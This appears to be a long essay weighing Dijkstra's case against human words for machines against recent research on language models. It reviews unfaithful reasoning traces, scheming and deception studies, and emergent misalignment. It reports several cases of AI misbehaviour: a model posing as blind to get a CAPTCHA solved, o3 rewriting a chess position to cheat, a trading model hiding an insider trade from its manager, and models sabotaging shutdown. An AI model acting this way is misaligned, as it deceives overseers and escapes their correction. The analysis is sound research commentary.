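The competition's specifications mostly concern a network's behaviour near particular inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove something about all inputs at once. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with an exact specification. On average the networks got 99.92% of all possible sequences right, and the researchers aimed to prove a high accuracy with as little computation as possible.

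There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, sequences. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this kind of operational reasoning is laborious and quickly becomes impossible as sequences get longer. To do better, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do the task. Attention gives each of the four numbers a share, and the shares add up to 1. A number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares.

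Suppose a network followed this rule exactly. The worst case would be a sequence such as 40, 39, 39, 39, in which the other three numbers are all just below the largest. The 40 would still get 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53%, and the 39s together only 47%, so the network would output 40. The largest number has a bigger lead in every other sequence. This argument covers all 17 million sequences in a few lines by using the structure of the problem, which makes a search unnecessary, just as colouring the chessboard did for the dominoes.

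Real networks follow the rule only roughly. Whatever the explanation leaves out remains in the weights as small irregularities, and a proof has to assume that these do as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof, with different amounts of explanation and different shortcuts. The results for three of them, averaged over the 151 networks, show the trade-off.

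| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every sequence | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separates attention from copying, and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the way attention grows with the size of the number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is even shorter, but it guarantees much less than the networks achieve. Removing one of its mathematical refinements leaves the proof about the same length but lowers the guarantee to 35%. In general, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

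According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle is the compounding of irregularities that have no known structure. In practice these irregularities mostly cancel out or stay small, but a proof can't assume this without a reason, and the worst case grows quickly as one part of the network feeds into the next. This already causes trouble with a single layer, so it will probably be worse in a model with 96 layers.

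Later work has extended the method a little. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks that learn a group operation, a mathematical rule for combining two elements into a third. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the proofs mainly to test explanations, since a vague or wrong account of a network will not produce a proof that is both short and strong. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) is an attempt to automate the procedure. A separate program first picks out patterns in a network's internal numbers, called features, and the method then estimates how much of the network's behaviour these features leave unexplained.

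These proofs support Dijkstra's view that understanding can replace a huge number of runs. But somebody had to study each part of a trained network to find out how it picks the largest of four numbers, a task that can be specified in one line. For a question such as whether a language model will give honest advice, we have neither a specification of the task nor an explanation of how the model does it.

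### Small changes and small effects

Dijkstra's second objection to mental words was that they liken a discrete machine to a continuous person. In support, he wrote in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* that computing has "no meaningful metric" by which small changes and small effects go together, and never will.

Two of his critics doubted this at the time. Parnas pointed out in Denning's collection that sensitivity to small changes isn't peculiar to digital machines. A bridge or a circuit resonates at certain frequencies, so a slight change of frequency can make it collapse or burn out. Scherlis granted that a single change can in principle have any effect on a program, but said that designers of large systems deliberately aim for "coarse continuity", so that a small investment brings a small improvement. He gave the operating system UNIX and the text editor Emacs as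 examples. He added that this smoothness may hide a complete redesign of some part of the system.

Training a neural network depends from the start on the continuity that Scherlis's designers had to work for. Suppose we want a program that computes 2*n* + 1 and begin with 1.9*n* + 1. For *n* = 3 it gives 6.7 instead of 7, so the squared error is 0.09. We can use calculus to predict how this error will change if we adjust the weight of 1.9. The slope is 2 × 3 × (6.7 − 7) = −1.8, so raising the weight by 0.01 should reduce the squared error by about 0.018. It actually falls by 0.0171, to 0.0729. Training, as in microgpt, relies on such a prediction for every weight. If small changes had unpredictable effects, these predictions would be useless, and nobody could train a network with a trillion weights.

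The method works because a squared error can shrink by small amounts, but a program either meets Dijkstra's kind of specification or doesn't. If the output has to be an odd number, for example, 1.91*n* + 1 is no closer to meeting the specification than 1.9*n* + 1. Training replaces such a specification with a score that can improve gradually, which is why trained networks are continuous and why they lack a specification.

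Dijkstra was thinking of changes to single bits, and he is right about those even in a trained network. A computer commonly stores a weight of 0.5 in 32 bits. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to about 0.50000006, which makes no noticeable difference. Flipping the second bit, which helps to set the scale of the number, changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would usually wreck the network. Both changes are the smallest possible if we count bits, but the distance the weight moves is minute in the first case and enormous in the second. Dijkstra said that a metric like this distance would never exist.

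Engineers rely on it when they round a finished language model's weights to 4 bits each to save memory, which usually does little harm. Some networks work with even coarser weights. The 2026 competition included three road-sign classifiers in which all or nearly all the weights are either +1 or −1. The best of them correctly classifies 96.45% of German test images, though its designers trained it with such weights rather than rounding them afterwards. The metric has exceptions. In some large language models, removing one particular weight out of billions reduces the output to gibberish.

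Dijkstra's premise holds up much better for inputs. For each of the three road-sign networks, the problems used three randomly chosen images and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps of brightness. The winning tool found a change that alters the classification in 36 of the 45 resulting problems, and no tool proved that any image was safe. A larger allowance includes all the smaller changes, so at most 3 steps must have been enough for most of the nine images. People would hardly notice such a difference. Inputs altered slightly to cause an error are called adversarial.

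The road-sign networks contain functions that jump from −1 to +1, which may make them unusually fragile. But a network without jumps can also be fragile. Suppose a network adds up 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, some with a weight of +1 and the rest with a weight of −1. If we raise each pixel with a positive weight by 1/255 and lower each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, nobody will see the difference, but the total rises by about 590 because all the changes push it in the same direction. This is closer to Parnas's resonance than to Dijkstra's flipped bit, since the output changes smoothly but very steeply.

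Training a network to be less sensitive makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include networks that classify small colour images into ten categories. One, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 per pixel, classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly. Another of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, classifies only 57.2% correctly, and the winning tool could prove its answer both correct and stable for only 35.5% of the images.

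In Smolin and Wilder's tests of language models, rewording a question mainly affected the weaker models. Wording also affects people's decisions, so this sensitivity doesn't distinguish machines from people in the way Dijkstra meant.

Dijkstra's practical warning is sounder than the premise behind it. He observed that we try a hammer on the smallest and the largest nail and then trust it with all the nails in between. Someone who says that a network "recognizes" stop signs is likely to test it as they would test a person, with a few signs in good and bad light, and then trust it with the rest. The road-sign networks might well pass that test and then fail because of a faint speckle that no driver would notice.

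## Where human words mislead about language models

Dijkstra's complaint about human connotations applies whether or not anybody wrote the program. In *On anthropomorphism in science*, he granted that a person and a thing may be alike in some respect, but he thought the likeness was always negligible compared with the differences. Once the likeness tempts us to describe the thing in human terms, "we immediately lose our control over which human connotations we drag into the picture". Most of those connotations don't fit, so the description misleads more than it helps.

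Dijkstra's example of a falling stone that "wants" to be at the centre of the earth shows two ways a human word can mislead. The word can suggest something false, here that a heavier stone falls faster because it wants this more. People can also defend the word by stretching its meaning until it suggests nothing definite, as Dijkstra shows by joking that the heavier stone is also lazier.

The joke is closer to the truth than Dijkstra let on. In Newton's physics, the earth pulls a stone of 2 kilograms twice as hard as a stone of 1 kilogram, but the heavier stone is also twice as hard to speed up. The two effects cancel:

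acceleration = pull / mass = (*m* × 9.8) / *m* = 9.8 metres per second, every second.

Physicists call a body's resistance to acceleration inertia, which is Latin for laziness. Newton's use of the idea works because we can measure force and mass separately and use them to predict other things, such as how a heavy cart moves when a spring pushes it. A word borrowed from human life does no harm once somebody has defined what it measures, as Halpern and Moses did for "knows". Dijkstra's argument applies to the words that nobody has defined this way.

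Dijkstra's premise that the likeness between programs and people is always negligible is doubtful for language models, because their weights are fitted to human writing. But this training also makes the likeness hard to judge, since the output would resemble human writing whatever process produced it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the resulting impression of a mind behind the words "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They add that a psychological description of a machine is not necessarily mistaken. We therefore have to check each such description separately.

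### How a model adds 36 and 59

Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can explain afterwards how they did it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku can do the same. The researchers picked out features in the network's internal numbers and traced which features led to which others.

Researchers found that Claude added two numbers ending in 6 and 9 by running two calculations in parallel. One gives the rough size of the sum and the other gives its last digit. If the rough calculation puts the sum somewhere from 90 to 99, the answer must be 95, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

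Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. If so, its explanation is a good account of how people add. The word "explain" misleads here because we expect someone who explains what they did to have some access to how they did it.

Anthropic's remark that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its methods implies that Claude failed to notice them. The tracing supports only a narrower claim, that Claude's explanation does not match the calculation the researchers found. Even that claim is provisional, because Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, even for short inputs, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The page also gives no count of how often explanation and calculation disagree over many sums.

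The researchers also traced reasoning that Claude wrote out before answering. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. Someone reading only the text could not have told these cases apart.

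### Text that looks like reasoning

Developers usually call the text that a model writes before its answer a reasoning trace or a thinking trace. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop using these names, which they think give people false confidence in both the text and the answer. One of their examples comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which presented its model R1 by highlighting a case where the model wrote "aha" partway through a problem, apparently after a sudden insight. A person's "aha" signals a change in the person's head, but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a model has no such inner state, and that its next step differs from the one before only because the text now contains one more word.

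That reply is too quick. Something in the network's computation made "aha" a likely next word, but we can't tell from the word alone what it was. The network may have detected a mistake a few lines earlier, or people who write out solutions may tend to put "aha" at about that point.

The training of such models gives another reason for caution. DeepSeek trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers in the right format, regardless of what the text before the answer contained. A trace that reaches the right answer through nonsense therefore gets the same reward as one with a valid derivation. R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek added training to make R1's more readable.

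Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether traces help because of their content. They used mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, because a standard search procedure called A* can solve these and leave a record that a program can check. A* builds on Dijkstra's own method for finding the shortest route. It keeps a list of cells to visit and always takes the one with the lowest value of

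*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start to that cell, and *h* estimates the steps left by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. The record lists the cells in the order in which the search reaches them, with both numbers.

The researchers trained networks of about 380 million weights from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. They trained one network only on mazes and their solutions. They trained another to output the A* record before the solution. For another, they swapped the records so that every maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. They then tested the networks on 1,000 new mazes of the same type.

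| What the network learned to write before the solution | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | – |
| The record for that maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| The record for a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The network trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, yet it solved slightly more mazes than the network trained on correct records. The gap was sometimes much larger for networks trained on cave-like mazes. On caves from an unfamiliar generator, the network trained on swapped records solved 95.4%, and the one trained on correct records solved 62.1%.

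Anyone who watched the network trained on correct records would have said that it searched the maze and then reported the route. The network trained on swapped records did as well without such a search in its text, though this doesn't prove that the first network ignored its own record. Further training provides better evidence on that point. The researchers took the cave network that had learned from correct records and rewarded it for correct solutions. The share of caves it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but among the solved caves, the share with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

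Valmeekam and colleagues also tested the common idea that a longer trace means the model is thinking harder. On mazes of the type used in training, trace length closely followed the amount of searching A* needed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match in order). On an unfamiliar type, the correlation was 0.02. Someone who had studied only the familiar mazes would have had excellent evidence for the idea but would have been wrong about the unfamiliar ones.

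### When the content does matter

The maze result does not hold for every kind of problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap with school mathematics and got a different result, although Kambhampati co-wrote all three papers. Its problems come from a generator that records which quantities each solution needs. One problem is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given that each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Thus 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14 organs per salt marsh.

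The table gives the percentage of correct answers from small networks (124 million weights) after different kinds of training. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, so problems that need 20 are harder than any the networks were trained on.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| From a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
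| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Correct, but with the opening scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |

A network that always answered 0 would score about 15%. The score with swapped traces was 81.7%, lower than the 87.6% with no traces at all. Most of those correct answers come from short problems, which a network can solve without writing anything down. On long problems, a correct trace helps a great deal, while a trace from a different problem is nearly useless. "Working it out on paper" is therefore a better description here than it was for the mazes.

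But for the last row, the researchers had shuffled the pieces of each trace's opening sentences, about a fifth of the text. The network learned to write an unreadable jumble followed by normal steps, and it did as well as the network trained on clean traces. So a trace can help a network a great deal without being a derivation that a person could follow.

Even the network trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23 operations. In just over half of these 750 cases, every name used was defined in the trace and every sum was right, so a reader would have had to compare the trace with the problem to find the mistake.

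A trace can contain such a mistake and still reach the right answer. If the trace adds the number of manatees in a marsh to the 18 organs, instead of the number of salivary glands, it still gets 39, because both numbers are 21. Some of the invalid traces may contain no worse mistake than this. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that they did not measure whether a trace records the computation that produced the answer, and that results for such small networks do not transfer directly to leading models.

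In larger models, researchers have looked for gaps between answer and trace by planting hints. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe tests with multiple-choice questions in which the prompt also contained a hint about the answer. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their traces mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. (Later in the paper, Summerfield and colleagues give 20–30% as the share of cases in which the traces fail to mention it. The earlier version fits better with the conclusion they report, that the traces are not faithful.)

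Researchers would need evidence beyond such omissions to show that a model is hiding something, because the trace may never have been a complete record. Some have nonetheless taken the omissions as a sign that models try to deceive the people who monitor them. The word "thinking" suggests that the trace should contain whatever led to the answer. When it doesn't, one can keep calling the trace "thinking" by adding that the model is hiding its thoughts, which resembles what happened in the example of the stone.

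The question matters in practice because investigators now read traces to find out why AI agents acted as they did. Puduppully and colleagues mention an August 2026 investigation in which the research organisations METR and Redwood Research read the traces of a large group of interacting agents. One agent's trace contained text about sacrificing its own success for the good of the group. The agent may have acted for that reason, but the mathematics results suggest that a plausible trace isn't enough to show it, especially when the task is unlike those on which anyone has checked the traces.

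### Scheming models and signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in their paper that studies of "scheming" repeat the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Many people took this for a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird.

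The psychologist Herb Terrace shared the excitement about teaching apes sign language until he recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and asked for an orange over and over in no grammatical order. Nim may have just learned to keep signing until he got food or tickling, which would explain the evidence equally well. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

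The comparison is most convincing where Summerfield and colleagues examine specific claims about models. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a human worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines. People who retell it rarely mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model. Another study reported that models often cheat at chess against a stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves may just be bad ones.

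Summerfield and colleagues also propose a way to test how much a finding depends on the way the scenario is framed. In some studies, a model is told to achieve a goal no matter what and also to let itself be shut down. If it sometimes avoids the shutdown, this sounds like a will to survive. Summerfield and colleagues would compare it with a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If its recommendation varies just as often, the shutdown result shows only how models respond to conflicting instructions.

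They use "deception" only for an agent that misleads another with false information while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth. A model that is mistaken does not qualify. In one experiment they describe that comes closer, a model managing a simulated share portfolio traded on an insider tip, wrote in its trace that it could not admit this, and gave its manager a different account. The record of the trade was part of the text the model was working from, so it had the correct information. In most cases the private representation is harder to establish, because researchers first need a way to find out what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein showed that a probe that seems to read beliefs can fail when someone adds the word "not".

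Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they concede that the chimpanzee comparison fails in one respect, because models, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly. Their comparison of a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster on stage tells us little about how the actor behaves at home, is weaker. A model that plays an intruder while connected to the internet may break into a real system, as happened in the incidents that Anthropic described in 2026. Whether the model was playing a role made no difference to the owners of those systems, but it matters for preventing the next incident. Mythos 5's traces often contained bad reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and the remedy for that may differ from the remedy for a secret plan.

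### Matching the word to the evidence

Summerfield and colleagues mostly criticize, but Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a scheme for deciding how much researchers can claim from a result. The scheme distinguishes three levels of evidence and covers research on any AI failure that people describe in human terms, such as deception, flattery or self-preservation.

- Behavioural: in a stated setting, and by a stated way of scoring, the model does a certain thing at a certain rate.
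- Functional: the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use. If the claim is that a model misleads people, the evidence has to come from people.
- Causal: a particular factor produces the behaviour. Researchers have to change that factor, see the behaviour change as predicted, and rule out other explanations.

A claim about what a model intends needs causal evidence, and Gupta and colleagues say researchers without it should make a weaker claim. Their example of good practice is research on why language models refuse harmful requests. The researchers found a pattern in the internal numbers of several models that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, but their general abilities barely changed.

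The shutdown studies show why researchers should consider other explanations. One team reported that some models sabotage their shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow shutdown, which suggests self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Calling the behaviour "self-preservation" presumes a cause, just as saying that a stone desires the centre of the earth does, and here the presumed cause was at least partly wrong.

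Gupta and colleagues also ran their own experiments, some of them on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers usually have another language model score the answers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline scores, the share of bad answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52% after training on toilet-related themes. So a rate of 5% after training on sinister-looking material would not show that the sinister content was responsible.

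In another experiment, they tested probes that other researchers had built to detect deception, using only honest material such as sarcasm, games in which every answer has to be wrong, and requests to translate a deceptive sentence. The probes often flagged this material as deceptive. A "deception probe" may therefore respond to falsehood or to the subject of deception, although its name suggests that it detects an intent to deceive.

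The most serious objection Gupta and colleagues consider is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco and fossil fuels, when "more evidence is needed" served as an excuse for delay. They answer that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, outside testing and incident reporting. A government can act on weak evidence as long as nobody presents it as strong. This is a good answer for those measures, but it helps less with deciding whether to release a model. They suggest restricting release on the basis of functional evidence, which may arrive only after people have been harmed.

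Another objection is that "deception" is a convenient word that policymakers understand and that helps researchers know what to look for. Gupta and colleagues accept this and ask only that researchers define the word in each study, for example as making false statements that increase the model's reward while it has access to the correct information. Dijkstra wanted to forbid such words, and he thought that researchers who used them would inevitably lose control over their connotations. Gupta and colleagues would let researchers keep the words and regain that control by defining them.

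### How common the wording is

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, quote Dijkstra's 1985 remark that the habit is too pervasive for his colleagues to notice the damage, and set out to measure how pervasive it has become. Their measure uses pronouns. They take a sentence about a model, system or network, blank out that word, and let RoBERTa, an older language model, estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The sentence's score is

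*A* = log( (*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it) ).

Suppose RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 6% and "it" a probability of 3% for the sentence "The model struggles to understand the question." The score is log 2, or about 0.69. If a sentence scores above zero, "he" and "she" together are more probable than "it", and an abstract counts as anthropomorphic if it has at least one such sentence.

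Ibrahim and Cheng applied this to 158,847 abstracts of computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. According to their text, the anthropomorphic share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers about large language models. Their graph of the same trend doesn't fit these numbers, because its axis runs only from 12% to 30%. According to the caption, the graph covers abstracts with more than one anthropomorphic sentence, which would explain the lower values, and the period ends in October 2024. The share rises in both the text and the graph, but its level is uncertain.

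The measure also gives high scores to harmless wording, such as talk of training a model, which doesn't imply that the model has a mind. Ibrahim and Cheng list the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, and these include "train", "prompt", "achieve" and "require" as well as "understand", "mislead" and "hallucinate".

Even a perfect count would not show that the wording does harm. In Dijkstra's 1971 proof, processes "want" to enter their critical sections, and in Halpern and Moses's theorems, processes "know" things. Both works would add to the count, though both are sound. To find harm, researchers would have to compare how many mistaken conclusions appear in papers with and without human words, which Ibrahim and Cheng did not do.

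Ibrahim and Cheng support their claim of harm with examples in which, they argue, thinking of models in human terms narrowed research. One is the assumption that a model should reason in ordinary language. Researchers have since built models that feed their internal numbers straight back into the network without turning them into words. Another is "sycophancy", the usual term for a model's tendency to agree with its user. The word makes it natural to prompt the model to be more independent or assertive, as one might advise a person, when looking for the cause in the training data could be more useful. These are reasonable suspicions, but Ibrahim and Cheng don't measure how much research was prevented by thinking of models this way.

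Ibrahim and Cheng also credit human comparisons with successes, including the discovery that models do better on many problems when a prompt tells them to think step by step. Human words have led to correct predictions about models as well as false ones. They therefore recommend that researchers keep using human comparisons and put more work into approaches that don't start from them.

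## Where human words predict what language models do

The claim that human words can lead to correct predictions about machines is older than language models. While Dijkstra was campaigning against mental words, John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that people sometimes need such words to state what they know about a program. He considered ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

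McCarthy's simplest example, chosen partly as a provocation, is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs or goals to the thermostat, and it doesn't understand the concept of "too cold".

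McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he pointed out that beliefs describe what different thermostats have in common. One may contain a metal strip that bends and another an electronic sensor. If we hold an ice cube against either, we can predict that the heat will come on, because the thermostat now "believes" that the room is too cold.

The words also helped him find a fault in his heating. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

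### When the text is at hand

McCarthy also considered the case that Dijkstra cared about, a program whose complete text we have. We could simulate such a program without ever mentioning beliefs, but McCarthy gave several reasons to mention them anyway. One is that the simulation may be a billion times too slow. Another is that ascribing beliefs may allow general statements about a program "that could not be obtained from any finite number of simulations". This directly contradicts Dijkstra's main argument, because Dijkstra wanted exactly such statements and thought that mental words made them harder to reach. McCarthy's list gives no example of such a statement, but Halpern and Moses later proved some in their theorems about "knows".

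McCarthy supported the point with an imaginary world based on the Game of Life. In the game, cells on a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule, and some patterns of cells work as computers. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* describes robots made of such patterns. They know the rule and the initial state of the whole grid, but they still can't calculate what the other robots will do next. Simulating their world takes longer than the world itself takes to run, and no shortcut can work for every pattern, because a robot could use it to predict its own next move and then make a different one. He claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would have to assume that the others do what they believe will achieve their goals.

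Dijkstra's complaint about stray connotations has less force against McCarthy than against most people who use mental words. McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time and preferred the ascription that explained the behaviour with the fewest beliefs, so a stone that just lies there would have none. This rule doesn't always pick out one set of beliefs. He suggested a second set for the thermostat and couldn't say which was better. He expected less ambiguity with more complicated machines, just as a coded message almost never has two sensible solutions unless it is very short.

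McCarthy thought that mental words are easiest to apply to machines whose structure we know, but most useful for those whose structure is "very incompletely known". The structure of Dijkstra's programs was known, but even people who have all of a trained network's weights don't understand most of its structure. So Dijkstra could be right to object to mental words for the programs of 1985, and those words could still be useful for the networks of 2026.

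The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking what he called the intentional stance. To take this stance, we treat the thing as rational, work out which beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those goals. Dennett thought there was no further fact to discover about whether it has beliefs. His usual example was a chess computer. We can predict that it will take an undefended queen without knowing anything about its program.

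A description in human words is worth using only if it predicts better than the best description without them, or predicts as well with less effort. For example, "the stone wants to be at the centre of the earth" correctly predicts that a stone will fall, but so does "heavy things fall".

### A network that produces characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, argue in detail in *The Persona Selection Model* that human words pass this test for AI assistants. Their account has two steps and builds on ideas that other writers had been discussing since 2022.

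A language model is first trained on a huge amount of human writing. To predict how a story continues, the network has to take account of what the characters want and believe. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story that the network behind the assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write before it had any training as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues use the word "personas" for the characters that a network can produce, which include real people, fictional people, and robots from films.

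Such a network already works as a crude assistant. Developers give it the beginning of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and it continues with what the Assistant would probably say. In the second step, developers train the network further on such dialogues to make the Assistant's lines more helpful and less harmful. According to the persona selection model, this training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the network could already produce.

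The model explains some behaviour that would be strange in an ordinary program. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and Claude continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of dangerous machines in stories about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal, so they think the answer came from such stories and did not reveal a real goal.

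They conclude that reasoning about the Assistant in human terms is useful. For example, if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, we can predict that it will also dislike being retrained to answer them. They also apply this reasoning to each training example, asking what sort of character would give this answer to this request and predicting that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character.

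### Bad code and bad characters

Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported. After training on answers to simple programming requests that contained insecure code, models expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, even in unrelated conversations. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model from the Chinese Qwen family, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

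Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before the extra training, the Assistant has a 97% chance of being a competent and honest programmer, a 2.9% chance of being a careless but honest one, and a 0.1% chance of being a malicious one. A competent programmer would write a given flawed answer once in a thousand times, and a malicious one half the time. For each flawed answer, we multiply each character's probability by the chance that character would write it, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. The malicious character's new probability depends on how often a careless programmer would write the same answer.

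| Flawed answers in training | Chance of malice if careless programmers write them 10% of the time | Chance of malice if careless programmers write them 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 46.2% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 3.3% |

If the flaws look deliberate, three examples are enough to make malice the most probable explanation. If they look like ordinary carelessness, malice never gets above 3.3%, however many examples there are. Plenty of honest people write insecure code, so someone who reasoned about characters in advance could have predicted either result. (Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat training as literally updating probabilities in this way.)

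Nobody seems to have predicted this result. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the experiment, told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that did. Before publication, his team gave other researchers a long list of possible experiments and results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. In a post that Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) reproduces, Evans reports that those researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler. The idea that language models produce characters was already about three years old. It explained the result well afterwards, but that is much easier than predicting it.

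Another experiment provides somewhat better evidence. Researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states. The character is much less ambiguous here, because few people use such names today.

People also disagree about whether "malicious" or "unfiltered" better describes the models trained on insecure code. The two words lead to different predictions, since an unfiltered speaker says kind things as readily as cruel ones. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a repetition of the experiment with GPT-4o. When the researchers asked their model what it would do as ruler of the world, it answered that it would make kindness mandatory and set up a network of empathy centres.

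The neutral description "Training makes insecure code more probable when users ask for code" would not have predicted the spread, because it concerns only requests for code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation in its subtitle, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. This could explain the hostile remarks, but hardly the 38 states, which have nothing to do with safety.

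A third neutral description does better. When a network learns to produce one kind of text, it also becomes more likely to produce other text that the same sort of writer tends to write. This covers both the bad code and the birds without ascribing malice to the machine. We still need human psychology to work out which kinds of text go together, but it is the psychology of the people who wrote the training data. The persona selection model makes nearly the same predictions, and it has the advantage that we can easily ask what sort of person would write a given text.

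### Asking for the bad behaviour

Marks and colleagues also rely on inoculation prompting, a method for preventing the spread. Developers change the training prompts to ask openly for the bad behaviour, and leave that request out when people later use the model. Insecure code is no longer a sign of malice when the prompt asks for it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

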